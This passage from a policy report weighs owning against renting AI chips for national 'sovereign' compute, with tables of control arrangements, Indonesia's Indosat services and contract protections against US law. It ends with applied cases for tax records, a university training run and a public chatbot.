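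On the earlier assumptions, the owned clusters would together cost about $11 million a year, and the rented chips would cost about $17 million if the universities used them all the time. Giving both groups the same number of chip-hours would isolate the effect of ownership, but a finance minister is more likely to ask how to get the most skill from a fixed budget, and answering that would mean giving both groups the same amount of money.

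A cheaper study could use programmes that already exist. When a government awards clusters by competition, researchers could compare universities that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost and rented instead. Work has begun on only 22 of India's 58 centres of excellence, so researchers could also compare early centres with later ones. That would show whether a centre builds skills, but it would test the effect of ownership only if some centres had their own chips and others rented.

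## Can mixed arrangements give local control without full ownership?

Mixed arrangements can give a country partial control. A country that doesn't own all the chips it uses can still decide who reads its data and keep its most important services running through a dispute. But it will still need American chips and updates, and no contract can exempt an American company from US law. How much control the country has depends mainly on who can log in to the machines and who can shut them down.

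### Who holds what in five arrangements

| Arrangement | Title to the chips | Encryption keys | Administrator access | Power to update or stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company's sovereign cloud | US company | Customer, if it chooses | US company, sometimes only through local staff | US company |
| US technology run by a local company | Depends on the contract | Customer or local company | Local company | Local company can stop it; US company supplies the updates |
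| Locally owned chips in a foreign company's building | Local owner | Local owner | Local owner | Owner runs the machines; landlord can cut the power; chip maker supplies updates |
| Regional cluster shared by several states | Joint body or host state | Each user, for stored data | Host's staff | Host, under rules the members agree |
| Small owned base with rented peaks | Owner for the base; cloud company for the rest | Owner for the base; customer can hold the rest | Owner for the base; cloud company for the rest | Owner for the base; cloud company for the rest |

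Of the mixed arrangements, a US company's sovereign cloud changes the least. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's version, in which customers can keep their keys outside Microsoft's cloud and revoke access at any time. *European Digital Sovereignty*, from the newsletter consensusdrift, explains that Google lets customers see and refuse attempts to access their data. Refusing keeps the data unreadable, but it doesn't stop Google from ending the service. Amazon has gone further in Europe by building a cloud that is physically separate from its other regions and run only by EU residents, though Amazon still owns it through German subsidiaries.

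In France, local companies run the American technology themselves. S3NS, which is mostly owned by the defence company Thales, runs Google's cloud software, while Bleu, a joint venture of Capgemini and Orange, runs Microsoft's. Meinhardt and colleagues describe this as protection against CLOUD Act demands, but it works only if the American supplier has no way to reach the data, such as remote maintenance.

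Some of these systems have no connection to the supplier's network. Meinhardt and colleagues cite the ones that the Malaysian company DNeX operates. The supplier can't switch off such a system remotely, but somebody has to bring in every update by hand. If the updates stop, the system keeps running but slowly becomes less secure, much like an owned cluster under sanctions.

The chips in Denmark's Gefion are locally owned but housed in a building run by a foreign company, Digital Realty. If Digital Realty cut the power or locked the owner out, the owner could move the chips to another building, which might take weeks if a suitable one had space.

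The best-known shared cluster is LUMI. A European public body owns it, Finland's national computing centre runs it, and the countries that helped pay for it share the computing time. Sharing could save small countries a lot of labour. Three separate clusters of 500 chips might need close to 30 specialists in total, while one cluster of 1,500 might need only a few more than ten. The countries could also take turns using most of the chips for large jobs.

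But two of the three countries would have to send their data abroad, and the host government could close the site during a dispute. The choice of host also affects chip supply, because a cluster in Thailand needs a US licence and one in Kenya doesn't. A treaty could deal with some of the legal problems. Whyman (2025) notes in *Sovereign Cloud–AI Conundrum*, a paper for CSIS, that Estonia and Monaco already back up state data in Luxembourg, in "data embassies" that remain under their full legal control. There is little evidence yet on how well shared AI clusters would work outside Europe.

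### How large should the owned base be?

A buyer should own only the chips it will use enough to make owning cheaper than renting. Suppose a ministry needs 24 chips around the clock, another 40 during a 40-hour working week, and a further 136 for three weeks a year. At the earlier assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, renting everything would cost about $1.09 million a year.

If the ministry owned 24 chips and rented the rest, it would pay about $880,000, including $50,000 for an engineer. Owning 64 would cost about $1.26 million in total, and owning all 200 about $3.2 million, even if one engineer could look after them. The 40 office-hours chips would be in use only 24 percent of the year. Even if rents doubled, the break-even point would be about 30 percent, so renting them would still be slightly cheaper.

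If a cloud company cut it off, the ministry would still have its own 24 chips and could continue whatever it runs at night. The saving depends on rented chips being available when the ministry wants them, and in 2026 they often weren't.

### What is running in Indonesia

Indosat, Indonesia's second-largest mobile company, announced two sovereign services in 2024, but only one, GPU Merdeka, is clearly operating. Through this service, Indosat's subsidiary Lintasarta rents out Nvidia chips. It launched with servers of eight H100s, and its sales page, *Deka GPU*, advertises unlimited data transfers in and out. Gordon (2026), in *Indosat CEO Vikram Sinha is building an AI for Indonesia’s local languages*, reports that the service's customers include banks and mining companies.

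The other service was Google Distributed Cloud, a version of Google's cloud that runs in someone else's data centre. Data Center Dynamics' *Indosat and Google Cloud team up for sovereign Indonesian cloud* reported that Indosat said it would sell the service through its data-centre business to customers in fields such as defence and health care, who could choose to run it without an outside connection. Developing Telecoms' *Indosat and Google Cloud offer sovereign cloud for enterprise AI* says Indosat "plans to offer" it. Since then, there has been no clear public sign that a customer is using it. Indosat does offer its users Google's Gemini, but that gives them a finished model without control over any machines.

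| Service | Owner of the chips | Who runs the machines | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU Merdeka | Indosat group | Lintasarta | Operating, with paying customers |
| Google Distributed Cloud through Indosat | Not public | Indosat, using Google's software | Announced in 2024; no clear sign of a live service |
| Google's cloud region in Jakarta | Google | Google | Operating |
| Zankore, a new venture with Indosat and Nvidia | Probably Zankore | Zankore, in several companies' buildings | First 200 megawatts planned for the first half of 2027 |

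GPU Merdeka is part of Indosat's fast-growing AI computing business. Indosat earned $33 million from renting out AI computing in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Fierce Network's *Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison bags $1B+ in contracted neocloud revenue*. At $3 an hour per chip, that would pay for renting about 2,500 chips constantly for six months. The company spent $182 million on GPUs in the same period and planned to spend another $446 million on data centres by the end of the year.

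Hancock (2026) reported in August that Indosat expected to own and operate about 28 megawatts of GPU capacity by the end of September (*Qatar's Ooredoo, Nvidia, and Nokia unveil multi-billion-dollar AI compute platform*). That is enough power for roughly 13,000 of Nvidia's newest chips.

A local company can still be mostly foreign-owned. Ooredoo of Qatar and CK Hutchison of Hong Kong together own 65.6 percent of Indosat, while the Indonesian state owns 9.6 percent. Qatar's government owns most of Ooredoo, which also owns 49 percent of Zankore. Domino Theory notes that Indonesia has a golden share in Indosat, a special share that usually lets a government veto certain major decisions. The state could perhaps block a sale, but it doesn't run the company.

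Local ownership does not put local users first either. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said demand for its GPUs had started with hyperscalers. Ooredoo's chief executive told Hancock that Zankore was "cherry-picking" its customers, partly by their finances. A university would struggle to compete for chips unless somebody reserved some for it. Universitas Gadjah Mada has such an arrangement. *Indosat, Nvidia launch AI center as telco expands AI infra* (Tomás, 2026) describes a centre that gives the university's researchers and students access to GPU Merdeka. A government that supports a private cluster with land, power or tax breaks could ask for a fixed share of the chip-hours in return.

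Under the November 2026 export rule, new chips for Indosat's GPU Merdeka need a licence because the company isn't headquartered in the United States. If Google owned the machines and Indosat only housed and ran them, Google could probably import them without a licence. Zankore will need licences too, unless its customers are American companies that count as the end users. The rule therefore makes it easier to expand services over which Indonesians would have less control.

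On 27 November, Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, said the government had prepared three measures in response to the US chip export rule (Antara News, *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls*, 2026). Four days later, the United States said it was ready to cooperate with Indonesia on secure exports (Antara News, *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia*, 2026). If that leads to quick licences, Indosat can keep expanding on its own chips. Indonesia also has a second local supplier in Telkom, which is state-controlled. Telkom launched its own sovereign platforms in October and is aiming for a gigawatt of AI data centres (Telecompaper, *Telkom launches sovereign digital technology platforms, targets 1GW AI data centre capacity*).

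### Stanford's survey of sovereign products

Meinhardt and colleagues at Stanford University reviewed what companies were selling as sovereign AI by June 2026. They collected announcements, company blogs and some news reports on five American companies: Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. They also looked less systematically at smaller companies around the world. Nvidia had led or supported "AI factories", its name for ready-made AI data centres, in 25 countries, and OpenAI had 18 partnerships under its programme for governments.

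The researchers conclude that these products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on the companies that sell them. Data may stay in the country and a local company may run the machines, but the chips, cloud software or models still come from the United States. This dependence can disrupt projects. In two of the researchers' cases, US export controls held up the chips for Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, and OpenAI itself chose to shelve a large British data-centre project. Using smaller suppliers rarely removes the dependence. Sovereign Australia AI, for example, relies on Nvidia's chips.

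The study is good evidence of what companies offer but not of how well it works. It doesn't compare prices or test whether any service would keep running after a cutoff. The researchers counted a product only if its seller presented it as a sovereignty product, so they left out Amazon's ordinary regional controls but included similar ones from Google and Microsoft. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all given money to the Stanford institute, and one of the researchers, James Landay, is a consultant to Google, though the study's conclusion is not favorable to those companies.

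In Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), Landay said that building a domestic cloud is more cost-efficient than buying a locally controlled product, but that buying may create more opportunities for domestic research. The published interview may have swapped the two options, since building a cloud would normally give local researchers more to do. The study has no cost figures that would settle this.

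A mixed arrangement can be worth paying for even if it only changes how a country depends on foreign companies. If a tax office moves its files from an American company's cloud region to a system run by local administrators, it still needs Nvidia's chips as much as before, but fewer people abroad can read the files.

### What the oil comparison adds

Yew and colleagues draw their oil comparison mainly from the decades before Middle Eastern governments nationalised the industry. The Iraq Petroleum Company was foreign-owned, despite its name and its Iraqi oil. In Iran, a British company calculated the government's royalties with complex formulas, which helped keep larger questions about control out of the negotiations.

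In the 1970s, new contracts gave oil-producing countries more ownership on paper, but governments that couldn't examine how the companies ran the oilfields still had little real authority over them. A ministry that owned a computing cluster but had no engineers who could read its logs would similarly have to rely on its contractor to tell it who had logged in.

Nationalisation is a poor model for AI compute. Taking over an oilfield gave a government decades of oil, but the chips in a foreign company's data centre might be useful for only five years after the government seized them, and it would probably struggle to buy more.

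### Do sovereign clouds cost more for the same security?

Whyman argues that sovereign clouds give governments more control than ordinary clouds, but cost more and offer no better technical security. Singapore's government has a dedicated cloud zone that it says costs two and a half times as much as its commercial cloud. The zone opened with about 20 major services, while the leading clouds have more than 200. Amazon's separate regions for the US government typically cost at least 20 percent more than its commercial ones.

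These figures are for cloud services in general, so the premium for AI chips could differ. If the same premiums applied to chips that normally rent for $3 an hour, owning would break even with renting at about 52 percent utilisation under Amazon's premium and 25 percent under Singapore's. A government that insists on a dedicated zone should therefore find out what its own cluster would cost.

Keeping all data inside the country can also be dangerous. After Russia invaded in 2022, Ukraine ended its data-localization rules and moved 10 million gigabytes of data to clouds abroad, including data from 42 government authorities.

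Whyman's claim about security is convincing when the threat is hackers, because a sovereign cloud usually runs the same software with the same defences. It is less convincing for a government worried about a foreign court order or sanctions. Whyman accepts that sovereign clouds give governments more visibility and control, which is what such a government is paying for. The US government itself pays extra for separate regions, so it presumably thinks some separation is worth the money.

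*European Cloud Adoption for National Security*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls exposure to the CLOUD Act and technical lock-in "often overstated" and treats dependence, poor transparency and geopolitical exposure as more serious. On that view, a buyer should worry less about where its files are stored than about whether it could keep operating without the supplier.

### Contract terms, and where US law overrides them

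| Term | What a customer could ask for | If US law forbids the service |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 90 days before any suspension that the law doesn't require | The notice may shrink to nothing |
| Limited suspension | The provider stops only the accounts and services that the law covers | The provider must still stop those |
| Exit help | Six months of continued service at the old price, and engineers to help with the move | The help may itself be illegal unless Washington allows time for it |
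| Data return | A daily copy on the customer's own storage, in a format other software can read | Copies already made are safe; the provider may be unable to make more |
| Continued operation | Licences that don't expire, spare parts on site, a deposited copy of the source code and trained local staff | Local staff may be able to keep the system running, but without the provider's help |
| Governing law | Local law, and local courts that can issue urgent orders | The clause binds the customer and the provider, not the US government |

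None of these terms lets an American company break US law. An Indonesian court could order the company's local subsidiary to restore a service while the US government threatened to prosecute the parent company if the subsidiary complied. The company would have to disobey one of them, and it has more to lose in the United States.

The most reliable terms are the ones the provider carries out before any dispute starts. A daily copy of the data is useful even if the provider later stops responding, while a promise to return the data within 30 days depends on the provider being allowed to act. The customer should also practise leaving, perhaps once a year, by using its copies to restore a service on machines the provider doesn't control.

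Customers can easily ask for a clause that limits the provider's right to suspend service, and it could matter a lot. Such a clause wouldn't have stopped a lawful order, but it would have given Nayara, the Indian refiner that Microsoft cut off, a stronger case in the Delhi court.

European customers already have some of these protections. *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty*, by the American law firm Baker Donelson, cites the EU's Data Act, which covers moving data between providers, and a separate law, DORA, which requires financial companies to plan for keeping their operations going. Under the Data Act, a provider can demand at most two months' notice from a customer that wants to leave. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, and the customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data.

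Microsoft has also promised to fight in court any government order to suspend its European cloud. It said it would store a copy of its source code in Switzerland and arrange for European companies to keep services going, according to Whyman. A lawsuit wouldn't necessarily delay the order, so the stored code and local partners probably protect customers more than the promise to sue. Customers in Africa or Southeast Asia could ask for the same terms, though those in small countries may not get them.

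When a local company runs American technology for a ministry, the ministry is protected only if both its contract with the company and the company's contract with its American supplier are sound. If the supplier can withdraw the software at 30 days' notice, the local company can't honestly promise the ministry a year of service. The ministry should ask to see the supplier's terms before signing.

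### Tax records, a training run and a public chatbot

Singapore reduces the cost of control by sorting government work by risk. It initially ran 30 percent of the work in ordinary commercial regions and plans to increase that share, while the dedicated zone handles sensitive applications. According to *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* from Tech Policy Press, the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act similarly has four tiers, with ownership and location rules that depend on how sensitive the infrastructure is.

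Tax records need the most control. The tax office uses them every day, the law may require them to stay in the country, and foreign intelligence agencies may want to read them. The office should own the machines that process the records, hold the encryption keys, and give administrator access only to its own staff or to contractors it can supervise. A few eight-chip servers may be enough, and they could be kept in a commercial building if the landlord can't open the racks. If local law allows it, an encrypted backup in a data embassy would protect the records against a fire or a war at home.

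If the tax office can't get chips, perhaps because it is waiting for a US licence, the next best choice is a disconnected system run by a local company. A sovereign cloud run by an American company gives less protection, because the company could still be ordered to hand over data or end the service. Customer-held encryption keys and confidential computing would reduce the risk to the data, but not the risk of losing the service.

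A university training run needs much less local control. Suppose the university is adapting an open model to published Indonesian texts, in a job the size of the Brazilian university's. Because the texts are already public, it can rent from the cheapest provider, at home or abroad. A premium like Singapore's would raise the price from about $97,000 to about $242,000. The university should instead save its unfinished weights to its own storage every day. If the provider cut it off, it would lose at most a day's work, worth about $4,600, plus the time needed to find other chips.

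A public chatbot that answers questions about school places or bus routes needs little confidential data, but many people will notice if it stops working. Demand rises and falls during the day, so the operator could own a small number of chips for the base load and rent more for the peaks. If it lost access to the rented chips, it could keep the service running on its own chips by using a smaller model or making people wait longer. The operator should keep transcripts on its own machines, or not keep them at all, because people will type in personal details even when told not to.

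The chatbot should use an open model so that the operator can move it to another supplier. Indosat and the technology company GoTo did this with Sahabat-AI, an open model for Indonesian languages. They launched a public chatbot based on it in June 2025, as Lim (2025) reports in *Indonesia’s Indosat and Goto unveil a new ‘sovereign AI’*. Sinha admits that Indosat's staff don't know how to make a business case for Sahabat-AI, so a government that wants a similar service may have to pay for both the base and the peaks.
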